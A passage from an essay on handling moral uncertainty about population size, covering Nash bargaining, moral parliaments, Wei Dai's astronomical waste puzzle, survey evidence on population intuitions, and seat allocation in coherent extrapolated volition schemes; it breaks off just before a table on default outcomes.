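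Voting methods based on pairwise contests avoid the invented scores. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, recommends the McKelvey uncovered set, which selects the options that no other option strongly defeats. But any method that uses only rankings ignores stakes, even between theories with a common scale. In Tarsney's example, Alice has 49 per cent credence in a theory on which one option is better by 1 unit, and 49 per cent in a closely related theory on which the other is better by 100. Her remaining 2 per cent is in a theory that only ranks the options, with the first on top. If she uses only the rankings, the first option wins by 51 to 49.

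An agent can keep those numbers, where they are available, by combining theories in stages. The agent first merges the theories that share a scale, then enters the result as one voter alongside the rest. Merged, the total and critical-level views have a credence of 0.5 and rank Medium first. If the person-affecting view supplies only a ranking, the final vote is a tie between Medium and Small. If all three views had voted separately for their top options, Small would have won. The agent could also combine the total and critical-level views by a Nash bargain before the vote, which would exclude the person-affecting view.

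The drawback is that changes in credence can have perverse effects. In a case adapted from MacAskill, an agent chooses between three futures, Small, Medium and Large. A view with a credence of 4/9 ranks Small first but assigns no numbers. Two other views share a scale. One, with a credence of 2/9, values the futures at 20, 10 and 0, and the other, with 3/9, values them at 0, 10 and 20. When merged, these two views favour Large and outvote the first by five to four. If the agent gives up the view with 2/9, her remaining credences become 4/7 and 3/7, and Small wins because she abandoned a view that favoured it. Tarsney argues that the main rival approaches have the same fault once the agent is also uncertain about facts, and tentatively concludes that combining theories in stages is the least bad approach.

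### When bad lives count and good lives do not

Many people are neutral about creating happy people but not about creating miserable ones, a combination called the procreation asymmetry. A simple formula for it adds the welfare of existing people to that of any new people whose lives are worse than nothing. The formula ranks all outcomes and gives meaningful differences between them, so a view based on it can enter a Nash bargain. But a reserve for existing people may no longer satisfy such a view.

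Suppose that one in a thousand of the 35,100 billion newcomers in the worked model's Nash result has a welfare of −10. The combined welfare of these people is −351 billion, while that of existing people is 99 billion. The asymmetric view therefore values the outcome at −252 billion, compared with almost 100 billion if nobody new existed. Enlarging the reserve cannot close this gap, because the total welfare of existing people can never exceed 100 billion. Doubling the number of newcomers would double the loss of 351 billion.

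Population growth therefore does not make the asymmetric view's stakes negligible under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). If newcomers have an average welfare of 6.4, each adds 6.4 on average on the total view and subtracts 0.01 on the asymmetric view. The ratio between these stakes is 640 to 1 for any number of newcomers, and it falls if misery is more common.

A deal could offer prevention of suffering instead of a larger reserve. If it cut the proportion of miserable lives to one in 100,000, the loss would be only 3.5 billion, and the deal would again achieve most of what is possible by the standards of the asymmetric view. It would also be better by the standards of the total view, apart from the resources used for prevention. But while a reserve can be handed over at the start, a promise of prevention has to be kept for as long as people are being born, and the delegate for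 the asymmetric view would have no remedy if it failed after the settlements were founded.

### A view that only permits and forbids

*Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer 2024) defends a version of the asymmetry on which suffering counts even in lives worth living. Suppose Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. On this view, her suffering is a reason not to create her, and her happiness does not require anyone to create her. Pummer avoids the conclusion that having almost any child is wrong by arguing that happiness gives a permitting reason, which can make an act permissible without making it obligatory. An agent may therefore create Amy or create nobody.

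If she could instead create Bobby with 60 years of happiness and no suffering, creating Amy would be wrong, because Amy's life contains no extra happiness to justify the suffering. This lets Pummer explain why we should adopt policies that make future lives better even when they change who is born. But it also means that whether creating Amy is permissible depends on the other options available. When no suffering is involved, Pummer accepts that an agent may create the less happy of two people. In Thornley's case with three options, Pummer's principles then seem to permit only creating Bobby at 100. On these principles, creating both people is wrong because it is much worse for Bobby, yet having that option makes it wrong to create only Amy at 1, because she would be better off if both were created.

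Pummer's view is about which acts are permissible, not which outcomes are better, so it provides no utilities for a bargain. Utilities cannot always be constructed from its comparisons, as in a case Pummer discusses where there are three possible people and each of three options creates two of them.

| Option | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | – |
| B | – | 100 | 50 |
| C | 50 | – | 100 |

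Amy has a complaint against C because she would be better off in A. Bobby has a similar complaint against A, and Carley has one against B. If these complaints decide the comparisons, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. No set of numbers can represent this cycle. Pummer describes several possible replies but does not choose between them.

Thornley would say that such a view is false anyway, because we are required to create happy people when all else is equal. An agent who finds the dilemma persuasive should lower her credence in person-affecting views, but she need not exclude them, since every population axiology has implausible implications and she might be wrong about which implications to accept.

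A view like Pummer's fits best into a procedure that asks each delegate which options are permissible. If living people fared equally well in every future and new lives contained little suffering, its delegates would probably approve all population sizes. Their votes would then favour no size over another, so the other delegates would decide the size even if the agent had 90 per cent credence in Pummer's view. This fits the view, since Pummer thinks that happiness alone creates no pressure to settle space but can help make settlement permissible. An agent who wanted the view to have more influence could let its delegates veto options they considered impermissible, but unless the veto required a minimum credence, a view she thought almost certainly false could block any future.

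## Bargains that cover many decisions and unknown stakes

In a single choice between two options, neither a Nash bargain nor a parliament lets a theory win just by having more at stake. Across several choices, a theory's delegate can trade, conceding choices that matter little to the theory in return for those that matter most. Trade might therefore give theories with very large stakes some of the control they have under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC).

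### Two choices, settled separately or together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can either kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She splits her credence equally between two moral theories. On a total utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. On a common-sense theory, killing one is much worse than letting two die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk.

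| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny settles each choice separately, using the anti-utopia disagreement point, the Nash rule requires her to toss a fair coin both times. Together, the two tosses have an expected value of 0 on both theories. There is a one-in-four chance that she kills somebody and gives the money to the homeless, which is worth −9 on both theories.

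If she treats the four combinations as a single choice, the rule selects letting two die and reducing extinction risk, a combination worth 9 on both theories. It follows each theory on the issue to which that theory assigns higher stakes. The rule selects this combination as long as she has at least 5 per cent credence in each theory. With separate bargains, her choice on each issue would follow a theory with 5 per cent credence only 5 per cent of the time.

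As in vote trading, the theories don't need a common scale. On the common-sense theory, the choice about killing matters 19 times as much as the choice about donating, and on the utilitarian theory the ratio is reversed.

Jenny should obviously combine these two choices, but the same reasoning would lead her to combine every decision she will ever face, which is unworkable. A usable method has to deal with smaller groups of decisions, and there is no natural place to draw the boundaries. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore want a method to treat a situation in much the same way under many different groupings, a condition they call small-world consistency. The Nash rule fails this condition, so grouping Jenny's decisions differently can change what she does.

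MEC avoids the problem if the exchange rate between the theories is fixed and the issues are separable under both theories. On the scale in the table, letting two die is better than killing by 9 in expectation, and reducing extinction risk is better than helping the homeless by the same amount. Because the values add up across the two choices, the best combination consists of the best option in each. An agent who recalculates range normalisation for every choice loses this advantage. Each theory's stake in each choice then becomes 1, so Jenny faces two exact ties, whereas she would choose the compromise if she normalised over the four combinations.

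Delegates could also build up a large deal gradually. Plant imagines a diner who would prefer to eat factory-farmed meat. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory on which eating it is seriously wrong and 60 per cent in one on which it is permissible. If the first theory has a strong duty not to harm and only a weak duty to help, while the second is classical utilitarianism, she could order the salad now and do more charity work later. The result is close to that of a single large bargain, but the delegates have to decide how much charity work to trade for the salad without knowing which decisions will come later or how much will depend on them.

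### Trading before anyone knows the stakes

The delegates may not know how many people could ever live. Suppose the universe is either large or small, with equal probability. On the total view, controlling the large universe is worth 1,000 and controlling the small one is worth 1. On a person-affecting view, controlling either is worth 1, because the same number of people count in both. For both views, the value of controlling part of a universe is proportional to the share controlled. The two views have equal weight, and the disagreement point is zero for both.

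If the delegates wait until they know the size, the Nash rule gives each of them half of whichever universe exists. If they bargain beforehand, let x be the total view's share of the large universe and y its share of the small one. Leaving out constant factors, the rule maximises

(1,000x + y) × (2 − x − y)

The product is highest when x is 1 and y is 0, which gives the total view the whole large universe and the person-affecting view the whole small one.

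| Time of bargain | Total view's share, large / small | Expected value, total view | Expected value, person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the size is known | 50% / 50% | 250.25 | 0.5 |
| Before, starting from zero | 100% / 0% | 500 | 0.5 |
| Before, starting from the later bargain | 75% / 0% | 375 | 0.625 |

Bargaining early almost exactly doubles the total view's expected value and leaves the person-affecting view's unchanged. That looks like a poor reward for a concession that helps the total view so much. The person-affecting view gains nothing because of the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the delegates fail to agree. If failing to agree only meant bargaining again later, the person-affecting delegate could insist on more than it would get then, and would receive a quarter of the large universe as well as all of the small one.

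The result that the living get nothing in a large universe also depends on the assumption that a share's value is proportional to its size. If a share's value to the person-affecting view instead rises with the square root of its size, the early bargain from zero gives that view a ninth of the large universe, and both views do better than they would by waiting.

Trade can give a theory with little credence full control of the large universe. Suppose the total view has a weight of 1 per cent and the large universe has a probability of 1 per cent. If the theories bargain after learning which universe exists, the total view gets 1 per cent of it. If they bargain beforehand, the total view gets the whole large universe and none of the small one. This raises its expected value about 91 times, and the person-affecting view loses nothing in expectation. If the universe turns out to be large, the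 result resembles overpowering, but the total view gained that control by giving up its influence in the small universe. If the large universe had a probability of one half, the total view could get only 2 per cent of it in the same trade.

Under MEC with fixed units, timing makes no difference, because the comparison in each universe is the same before and after the agent learns the universe's size. Timing does matter under range-normalised MEC. With equal credences, normalising before the agent learns the size gives the same split as the early bargain from zero, while normalising afterwards gives a tie.

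### Wei Dai's argument about a small universe

Wei Dai drew an awkward conclusion from trades like these in a 2014 LessWrong post, *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* "Astronomical waste" is the value lost if the universe's resources never support good lives. People once thought the universe might allow unlimited computation, but Dai takes the best current guess to be a finite total of roughly 10¹²⁰ operations.

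The post imagines two people a few years earlier, when they thought it equally likely that the universe could support either 10¹²⁰ operations or at least a vastly larger number, a tower of exponents trillions of levels high. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about the near future. They could agree that Tom will give Eve his entire fortune of $1 million if the universe turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be vast. Tom gladly accepts, even though he might have to pay ten times as much as Eve, because extra money is worth far more to him when it can improve the prospects of a vast universe.

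Delegates in one person's moral parliament could have traded votes on similar terms. The universe now appears to be small, so the delegates who care about astronomical waste would have given up their influence over what happens in it. An agent who honours that bargain should largely stop caring about filling the universe with good lives, even though 10¹²⁰ operations could support an enormous number of them. Wei Dai did not simply accept this conclusion, because he still seemed to care about astronomical waste in a universe that small.

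In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, richard_ngo (2019) asked for fuller treatments of the idea. Wei Dai replied that the puzzle was "a central open problem in the moral parliament model" and that a version of it also applies to MEC. John Maxwell suggested there that all the delegates could share one discount rate, or that the parliament could treat discounting and altruism as separate questions. But he suspected that similar problems might arise without discounting. The case of the two universes supports him, because neither view in it discounts anything.

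Wei Dai's later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* restates the argument and concedes that a total utilitarian might reject it. It suggests that such people look for value beyond this universe, for example by escaping into a richer one if we live in a simulation. This is very speculative, but it would also affect the terms of the original deal. If control of a small universe could lead to influence over a larger one, the total view's delegates would have had more reason to keep that control.

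### Whether theories are bound by deals they never made

The simplest reply is that nobody made the deal. If a neighbour says you would have agreed last week to bet on a match and would have lost, you do not owe him money. A moral theory has even less claim on an agent, because a theory can't rely on a promise.

But the case for honouring the deal rests on which policy an agent should have, not on promises. Splitting whichever universe exists is worth 250.25 on the total view and 0.5 on the person-affecting view. A policy of giving 75 per cent of a large universe to the first view, and everything else to the second, is better on both. An agent who refuses all such trades therefore follows a policy that is worse by every standard she takes seriously. Some decision theorists think that a rational agent should act on the policy she would have chosen before seeing the evidence, even when following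 it now brings no benefit. This is called updateless reasoning. Most people find it strange in a case like this one, because the total view's reward lies in a universe that does not exist.

Another reply keeps hypothetical deals but binds the agent only to those the delegates would have made if they had then had her present evidence. If she now knows the universe is small, the total view's delegate would not have traded away its share, so each view gets half. This is the intuitive answer, and it is appealing when the old evidence was bad. It would be odd if misreading an astronomy paper once committed someone to living by a view in which she has little credence.

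However, the repair also cancels deals that were sensible when the delegates made them. An insurer would not have sold a policy on a house it knew would burn down, but it should still pay the claim. If the agent applies the repair in every case, the total view doesn't get the large universe when it exists either, and she loses all the gains from trading on uncertainty. To keep some of them, she would need to distinguish evidence that an earlier estimate was unreasonable from evidence that only reveals how a reasonable gamble turned out, and discoveries in cosmology can provide both.

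### The choice of a starting point

The terms of a hypothetical deal also depend on when it was made. In the example with equal weights, the division of the large universe depends heavily on the prior probability that it exists. If that probability was 90 per cent, the total view would get only 56 per cent of the large universe. The division of the small universe is much less sensitive, since the total view keeps part of it only if the prior probability of the large one was below about 1 in 1,000. In Wei Dai's example, the larger number is so large that almost any probability above zero would lead the total view's delegates to give up the smaller universe. The Nash model does not cover an infinite universe.

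The agent must also decide what the delegates were uncertain about when they bargained. If they were uncertain about the size of the universe, the total view has given up its influence here, because our universe is small compared with one of unlimited computation. But they could have bargained without knowing whether the agent would be an ordinary person or someone with power over the whole future. A person-affecting delegate, or one who cares mainly about keeping moral rules, might then give up control over the rare powerful agents in exchange for control over everyone else. If the agent is designing an extrapolation scheme, she is in the high-stakes case, and the total view should control her choice.

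Both stories rely on the same kind of imaginary deal but give opposite advice about the same decision. Setting the deal before any evidence is available would still require someone to assign a probability to each kind of universe and each level of influence, though that starting point might seem less arbitrary. The Nash rule does not supply those probabilities.

### Commitment, and learning about ethics afterwards

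An agent can avoid much of this difficulty by making only deals that depend on facts she doesn't yet know, since no one then has to imagine a deal in the past. She might not know how many planets humanity can reach, for example, and her delegates could agree now on how the division will depend on the answer. But once she learns the answer, one side will want to cancel, as the presentist delegate did in the deal over settlements. The total view's delegate gains by demanding an equal share if humanity can reach few planets, and the person-affecting delegate gains by demanding one if it can reach many.

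The designers of an extrapolation scheme could prevent this by fixing the terms in advance. They would also have to specify how to measure the relevant facts, because each side would have reason to dispute the measurement. The terms would have more authority if living people had agreed to them, since people can consent to a risk and rely on others to keep their word.

Commitment is harder to defend when the agent may learn about ethics as well as about the universe. Suppose she makes the early bargain from zero with equal credence in the two views. She then discovers that the universe is small, and a new argument raises her credence in the total view to 99 per cent. To keep the bargain, she must give the whole universe to the other view, which she now thinks is almost certainly false.

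Running the early bargain again with her new credences does not help. Even with a weight of 99 per cent, the total view does best by taking the whole large universe and conceding the small one, which raises its expected value from about 495 to 500. It keeps part of the small universe only if its weight is above about 99.9 per cent. This is overpowering in reverse, because in a small universe the early bargain lets a theory with 1 per cent credence decide everything, since its rival had so much more at stake in the large universe, which does not exist.

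The delegates could instead allow for learning by agreeing that their later shares will match the agent's later credences. Suppose the agent expects her credence in the total view to move from 50 per cent to either 90 or 10 per cent, with equal probability. If her credences are well calibrated and the total view is true, there is a 90 per cent chance that her credence in it will rise. A delegate who is certain of the total view therefore expects a share of 82 per cent (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10). For the same reason, a delegate who is certain of the person-affecting view also expects 82 per cent. Both would prefer this agreement to a fixed 50 per cent share, even though their actual shares must add up to 100 per cent.

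Delegates who use the agent's own probabilities would be less enthusiastic. Each would expect to get half on average, and a delegate whose view has diminishing returns would prefer a guaranteed half to a gamble that yields either 10 or 90 per cent. Such delegates might agree to fix the shares permanently, and the agent's later discoveries about ethics would then not affect what she does.

A parliament that meets again for each decision reflects the agent's current credences but misses trades between decisions. One that meets only once can make those trades, but it must plan in advance for every way her credences might change. As a compromise, delegates could trade only the resources that she must commit now, and the rest could be divided later according to her credences at that time. This works for a fund that she spends over many years, but not for a decision that commits nearly everything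 at once, as an early decision about the size of the future population might.

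## Surveys of population intuitions and simulated moral parliaments

The agent's credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in earlier sections were illustrative. If an extrapolation scheme gave each view seats in proportion to its support, somebody would have to measure that support. Surveys can measure what people now think about population, but not their extrapolated views.

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) report nine online experiments with participants from the United States. Across the individual studies, they recruited 4,776 people (the abstract gives 5,776) and analysed the answers of 4,191.

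### Adding happy people

Two of the experiments tested whether people are neutral about creating happy lives. In the first, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people, all at 0 on a happiness scale from −100 to 100. They rated how adding one person would change this world, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for a newcomer at 100 and 3.08 for a newcomer at −100. Both are about one point from the neutral rating of 4, so participants considered the happy life roughly as good as the miserable one was bad. The second experiment, with 369 participants, had the same pattern. Ratings were further from neutral when the world started empty (5.64 and 2.38) than when it started with 10 billion people (4.74 and 3.14).

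This is evidence against neutrality and the procreation asymmetry as descriptions of what people typically think. It is weaker evidence for the total view, because the happy newcomer was much better off than everyone else, so adding her also raised the average, and nobody had to give anything up for her. In a bargain over population size, a person-affecting delegate would object mainly to such sacrifices.

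An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought that the prospect of a happy life and the prospect of a miserable one were both morally relevant. Another 15 per cent thought that only the prospect of a miserable life was relevant.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the nine experiments. One of them, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in the result about neutrality, according to a summary by David Reinstein. Bruers expects people's answers to depend on which populations are available, and thinks the asymmetry may appeal to them more when it helps avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

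Support for adding happy people also fell as the numbers grew. In another experiment, 789 participants chose between two civilisations, one ten times larger than the other. For those who considered happy civilisations, a rating of 7 meant a strong preference for the larger one. The average rating was 5.12 for sizes of 1,000 and 10,000, 4.33 for 1 million and 10 million, and 3.71 for 1 billion and 10 billion. The last figure is a slight preference for the smaller civilisation, whereas on the total view the larger happy civilisation is always better. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. The instructions ruled out crowding and scarcity, but several participants mentioned crowding in their comments, so these answers may partly reflect practical worries.

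### Weighing suffering against happiness

Participants also considered a world of 1,000 people, some feeling as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, they said about 76 per cent must be happy for the world to be better than no world at all, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

Torture may be more intense than falling in love. When the researchers described mild feelings and said that the good and bad ones were equally intense, the average fell to 62 per cent. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51. Many people therefore weigh equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally, despite the higher average.

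Bruers suggests that the question's wording may explain the remaining difference, because it asks when a world is "overall positive". If people would also want 62 per cent of inhabitants to be unhappy before calling a world overall negative, they are weighing happiness and suffering equally and treating the worlds in between as neither positive nor negative. Asking people both questions would settle this.

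People seem to demand much more happiness when they imagine creating a world themselves. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering, reports that participants wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. Caviola and colleagues mention preliminary studies in which a button scenario also raised the ratio, but caution that framing could explain part of the difference.

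For population size, the ratio may matter less than whether happy lives count at all. In the earlier example, newcomers had an average welfare of 6.4, and one in a thousand had a welfare of −10. On the total view, tripling the weight of that suffering lowers the average newcomer's contribution from 6.4 to 6.38, and multiplying the weight by 100 lowers the contribution to about 5.4. The contribution is negative only on a view like the asymmetric one, which gives no weight to the other 999 lives.

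### Average welfare, total welfare and reflection

When 825 participants compared 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 with 6,000 people at 40, they clearly preferred the smaller, happier group. Total happiness is the same in both groups, but only 47 per cent of participants recognised this. The preference was the same among participants who answered all the questions about averages and totals correctly, so arithmetic errors do not explain it.

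In another experiment, 461 participants compared 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 or −100 with a larger population at a less extreme level. The researchers told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard. The table shows the average ratings for happy populations, on a scale from 1 (definitely prefer the 1,000 people) to 7 (definitely prefer the larger population).

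| Alternative to 1,000 people at 100 | First reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants accepted some loss of average happiness for a larger total, but increasing the population at level 50 from 100,000 to a billion hardly changed their answers. The typical participant therefore follows neither the total view nor the average view. Reflection moved answers towards the total view in every row, but the effect was small, accounting for only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers.

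The last experiment asked 482 people about mere additions. In one version, they compared 1,000 people at −100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. On average they slightly preferred the second population, which contains nearly twice as much suffering but has a better average. Yet when asked in general terms, participants said it was bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if they were less unhappy than the average.

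An extrapolation scheme would have to resolve conflicts like this one, and the result may depend on how people are asked to think. In *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, Schönegger and Grodeck (2022) let 600 participants endorse principles of population ethics and then judge specific cases. If a judgement conflicted with a principle, participants could revoke the principle, revise the judgement or leave the conflict unresolved. They were more likely to give up principles than judgements about cases. Resolving the conflict over mere additions this way would mean keeping the preference for a better average and dropping the principle against adding unhappy people, whereas the instruction to think long and hard pushed answers in the opposite direction.

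### From answers to seats

An average rating does not show how many people hold each view. The anonymous second evaluator for The Unjournal objects that the average of very different moral positions may not be anybody's position. In the experiment on mere additions, when the newcomers were at 10 or −10, 40 per cent of participants gave the strongest answer for the better average and 7 per cent gave the strongest answer for the better total. When the newcomers were at 90 or −90, the figures were 17 and 16 per cent. If seats were allotted by these answers alone, the average view would have nearly six times as many seats as the total view in the first case and about the same number in the second.

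Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, estimated a separate set of preferences for each participant. They asked 115 adults in the United Kingdom to divide a budget between two groups in 22 scenarios. Each group's share determined its quality of life, on a scale from 0 for the worst health participants could imagine to 100 for the best. In 12 scenarios, participants also chose whether to create one of the groups. Allanson and Robson then fitted a formula that had parameters for aversion to inequality, for average or total welfare, and for a critical level, and that allowed for random mistakes.

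The study classifies 63.3 per cent of participants as maximising total welfare and 21.5 per cent as maximising average welfare. The largest group, 39.2 per cent, maximises total welfare with a critical level of zero. These percentages match counts out of 79 people, not 115: 50 favoured totals, 17 favoured averages and 12 were in between. Of the 50 who favoured totals, 19 had a positive critical level.

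Giving the total view 31 seats and the critical-level view 19 on this basis would be a mistake. Zero on the health scale is the worst health imaginable, and many people would consider a life spent in that state worse than no life. A supporter of the total view who thinks life becomes worth living at 20 on this scale would appear to have a critical level of 20. The formula also cannot represent a person-affecting view. Someone who refused to create a second group because it would take resources from the first might appear to have a very high critical level.

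Taken at face value, the two studies put support for the total view at 7 to 63 per cent. Much of that gap comes from differences in questions and definitions, so a larger sample would not remove it. Both experiments also leave some people out. Caviola and colleagues excluded 67 participants from the study of mere additions because they did not accept that lives at negative happiness levels are not worth living. That is reasonable in an experiment that depends on this premise, but a parliament meant to represent everyone could not exclude people for rejecting its happiness scale.

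There is little comparable evidence about specialists. The *PhilPapers Survey 2020* did not ask professional philosophers about the total view or the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2021, 29 economists and philosophers jointly argued that a theory of population ethics can be adequate without avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Their joint statement does not show what share of the field agrees, or how many of the 29 accept the conclusion itself.

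### Running a parliament in software

The *Moral Parliament Tool* from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to do the most good, divides a charitable budget among projects. Users choose how much weight each worldview has in the parliament. Each worldview combines moral commitments with an attitude to risk. It specifies how much importance to give different beneficiaries, such as future people or particular kinds of animals, and different effects on them. Each project has estimates of whom it helps, how, and on what scale. The software uses these inputs to calculate how good each project is according to each worldview.

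Users then set the number of delegates for each worldview and choose a rule for combining their verdicts. They can also specify how quickly returns diminish as a project receives more money. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the rules, separates democratic methods, which use voting or bargaining, from methods such as following one's favourite theory or maximising a social welfare function.

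An example with invented numbers shows how the same parliament can reach different decisions. The table gives the value of spending the whole budget on each of three projects.

| Worldview | Delegates | Health care | Preventing extinction | Preventing future misery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 30 | 10 | 101 | 20 |
| Person-affecting | 45 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Asymmetric | 25 | 10 | −4 | 20 |

| Rule | Result |
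|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Health care |
| MEC | Preventing extinction |
| Ranked-choice voting | Health care |
| Borda count | Preventing future misery |
| Approval of projects at least 50% as good as the best | Health care |
| Approval of projects at least 15% as good as the best | Preventing future misery |
| Proportional division | 45% health care, 30% extinction, 25% misery |

In ranked-choice voting, the project with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters' votes go to their next choice. The asymmetric delegates' votes therefore move to health care, which wins by 70 to 30. Preventing misery wins the Borda count because no worldview ranks it last. It also wins the approval vote when delegates have a low threshold, since all 100 then approve of it.

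If new survey evidence moved 16 seats from the person-affecting view to the total view, my favourite theory would switch to preventing extinction, and the other rules that pick a single project would give the same results as before. If preventing extinction instead turned out to be a fifth as effective, MEC would switch to preventing misery, and the three rules that use only rankings would not change their results. In this example at least, an error of 16 seats matters less than the choice of voting rule.

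Users of the real tool have noticed something similar. In Rethink Priorities' *AMA* (2024), a question-and-answer session, Hayley Clatterbuck of its research team said the aggregation method makes a striking difference. Approval voting led to very different recommendations from giving every worldview a share of the budget. In Rethink Priorities' parliament for choosing which animals to help, shrimp won under both the Borda count and ranked-choice voting.

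This result does not show that helping shrimp is the best use of money. It depends on estimates of how likely shrimp are to be sentient, how much welfare they can have and how much the projects achieve, and Rethink Priorities calls its assumptions about these contentious. Rethink Priorities' *Navigating bioethical disagreements* uses invented public health projects and assumes that they all have effects of about the same size, so that moral differences stand out. This assumption removes the differences in scale that cause overpowering. Rethink Priorities' *Distributing movement building resources* uses a model with some key settings that the team does not endorse.

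The number of delegates each view gets is also an assumption. Rethink Priorities supplies five ready-made parliaments, but users can reallocate the seats to reflect a target population or the weight they think different stakeholders deserve. For a parliament of views on population value, users would also have to enter how good each future is according to each view, and the surveys are little help with that.

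Language models could play the delegates instead. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests, without testing the idea, that a powerful AI could decide how to act by simulating a moral parliament. A useful test would change how many seats each view holds while keeping the motions and instructions the same. If even large changes in the seats left the decisions the same, the model's training probably influenced them more than the weights its designers gave each view.

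## Proposals for settling the disagreement inside an extrapolation scheme

Yudkowsky's later account of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), on Arbital, includes a version of the moral parliament. It uses Bostrom's idea that a party can spend its limited influence on the decisions it cares about most. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent machines, so even a small group of extrapolated vegans should be able to protect animals. Population size is harder to settle this way because large groups may care intensely about opposite outcomes. Before delegates can bargain over it, the designers must decide who gets a seat and what happens if the talks fail.

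### Seats for persons or seats for theories

Bostrom's original parliament gave seats to moral theories in proportion to one agent's credence in each, while the version for CEV gives seats to extrapolated people. The two can choose different futures even when they draw on the same opinions.

Suppose 60 people have a credence of 0.55 in the person-affecting view and 0.45 in the total view, while 40 others are certain of the total view. They must choose between Small (10 billion people at a welfare of 80) and Large (a trillion people at 5). If each person has one seat and backs her favourite theory, Small wins by 60 to 40. If the designers instead give each theory seats in proportion to its average credence, the person-affecting view gets 33 seats, the total view gets 67, and Large wins. Under the Nash rule with the anti-utopia point, the same change lowers the probability of Small from 60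 to 33 per cent.

The result with personal seats also depends on how each extrapolated person handles her own doubt. If the 60 unsure people maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC) and treat a unit of welfare as worth the same on both views, they value Small at 800 billion and Large at about 2,280 billion. All 100 people then vote for Large.

The best argument for personal seats is that people can consent to an arrangement, complain about it or obstruct it. People also want things that no moral theory recommends, such as a good life for their own children. Personal seats also spare the designers from deciding what counts as a single theory. Theory seats make better use of what people believe. In the example, 60 people each have a 0.45 credence in the total view, but personal seats ignore it because none of them ranks that view first. A scheme could get both advantages by letting each delegate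 split her vote in proportion to her person's credences, which produces the same totals as averaging.

A commenter beneath the Arbital article objects that equal weights for persons take a great deal of influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that methods that give every agent an equal say might count a digital thermostat as much as a complex mind, and that they offer powerful agents little reason to take part. Weights based on bargaining power solve the second problem, it adds, but come close to "might makes right".

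### Who is on the list

Giving each person a seat creates an incentive to create more people. Suppose 6 billion of the 10 billion voters hold the person-affecting view and 4 billion hold the total view. If people created later can also vote, the total view's supporters can gain a majority by creating a little over 2 billion people who agree with them, and can then vote to create more. This would take decades with humans, but voters who are software can copy themselves in moments.

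*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that ordinary democratic principles would give such a population control of the state, including its property laws. The paper suggests that anyone who duplicates herself might have to share her vote with the copies, so that a person and her nine copies would each have a tenth of a vote. This removes the incentive to make copies for their votes while still giving the copies a say. The rule is less attractive for children, since a parent who shared her vote with three of them would lose most of it.

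Arbital instead extrapolates only people who are alive. Its argument for leaving out other mammals also applies to future people. If leaving a group out is a mistake, the extrapolated voters can correct it by letting the group in, but if they wrongly include a group, the newcomers may outvote everyone who would have corrected the error. Arbital admits that the same reasoning would justify extrapolating only the people who build the machine. It therefore relies on the political reason that living people, unlike nonexistent people, can withdraw their support. This explains why restricting the list to living people might prevent conflict, but it does little to show that the restriction is fair.

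The closing date also matters, because if the list closed in ten years, supporters of a larger population would have a reason to have as many children as possible before then. A date that has already passed avoids this incentive, with the small drawback of excluding recent babies.

A closed electorate may also treat newcomers badly. Arbital imagines that 90 per cent of extrapolated humanity would be happy to own artificial minds as slaves, and would gain so much from it that the minority could not bargain them out of it. The article proposes a check in stages:

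1. The machine works out what everyone alive would want, then asks the extrapolated contributors to the project whether to accept it. The contributors, weighted by what they contributed, can only say yes or no.
2. If they say no, the machine extrapolates everyone again but drops any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote again.
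3. If they still say no, the machine shuts down safely and people think again or follow a fallback agreed in advance.

The machine also removes strategic motives from the contributors' judgment, so they judge only whether the plan is too horrible to allow, not whether refusing it would get them something better. This stops a contributor who merely prefers a larger population from using the check to get one. It doesn't help artificial minds if the contributors are also indifferent to them.

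### What happens if there is no agreement

A safe shutdown is one possible default. Another is to draw lots, as Arbital suggests for two people who want different juice when only one kind can be brought. A third is to preserve the present population, which could mean either that nobody new is born, which is Small, or that each generation replaces the last, so that 10 billion people are alive at any time. Ten such generations with a welfare of 30 would be Medium.

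The table shows which of Small, Medium and Large the Nash rule selects under each default when the total, critical-level and person-affecting views have equal weight. In this example, a shutdown is equally likely to lead to an early catastrophe, which leaves living people with a welfare of 20 and no successors, or to uncontrolled growth, which results in Large.

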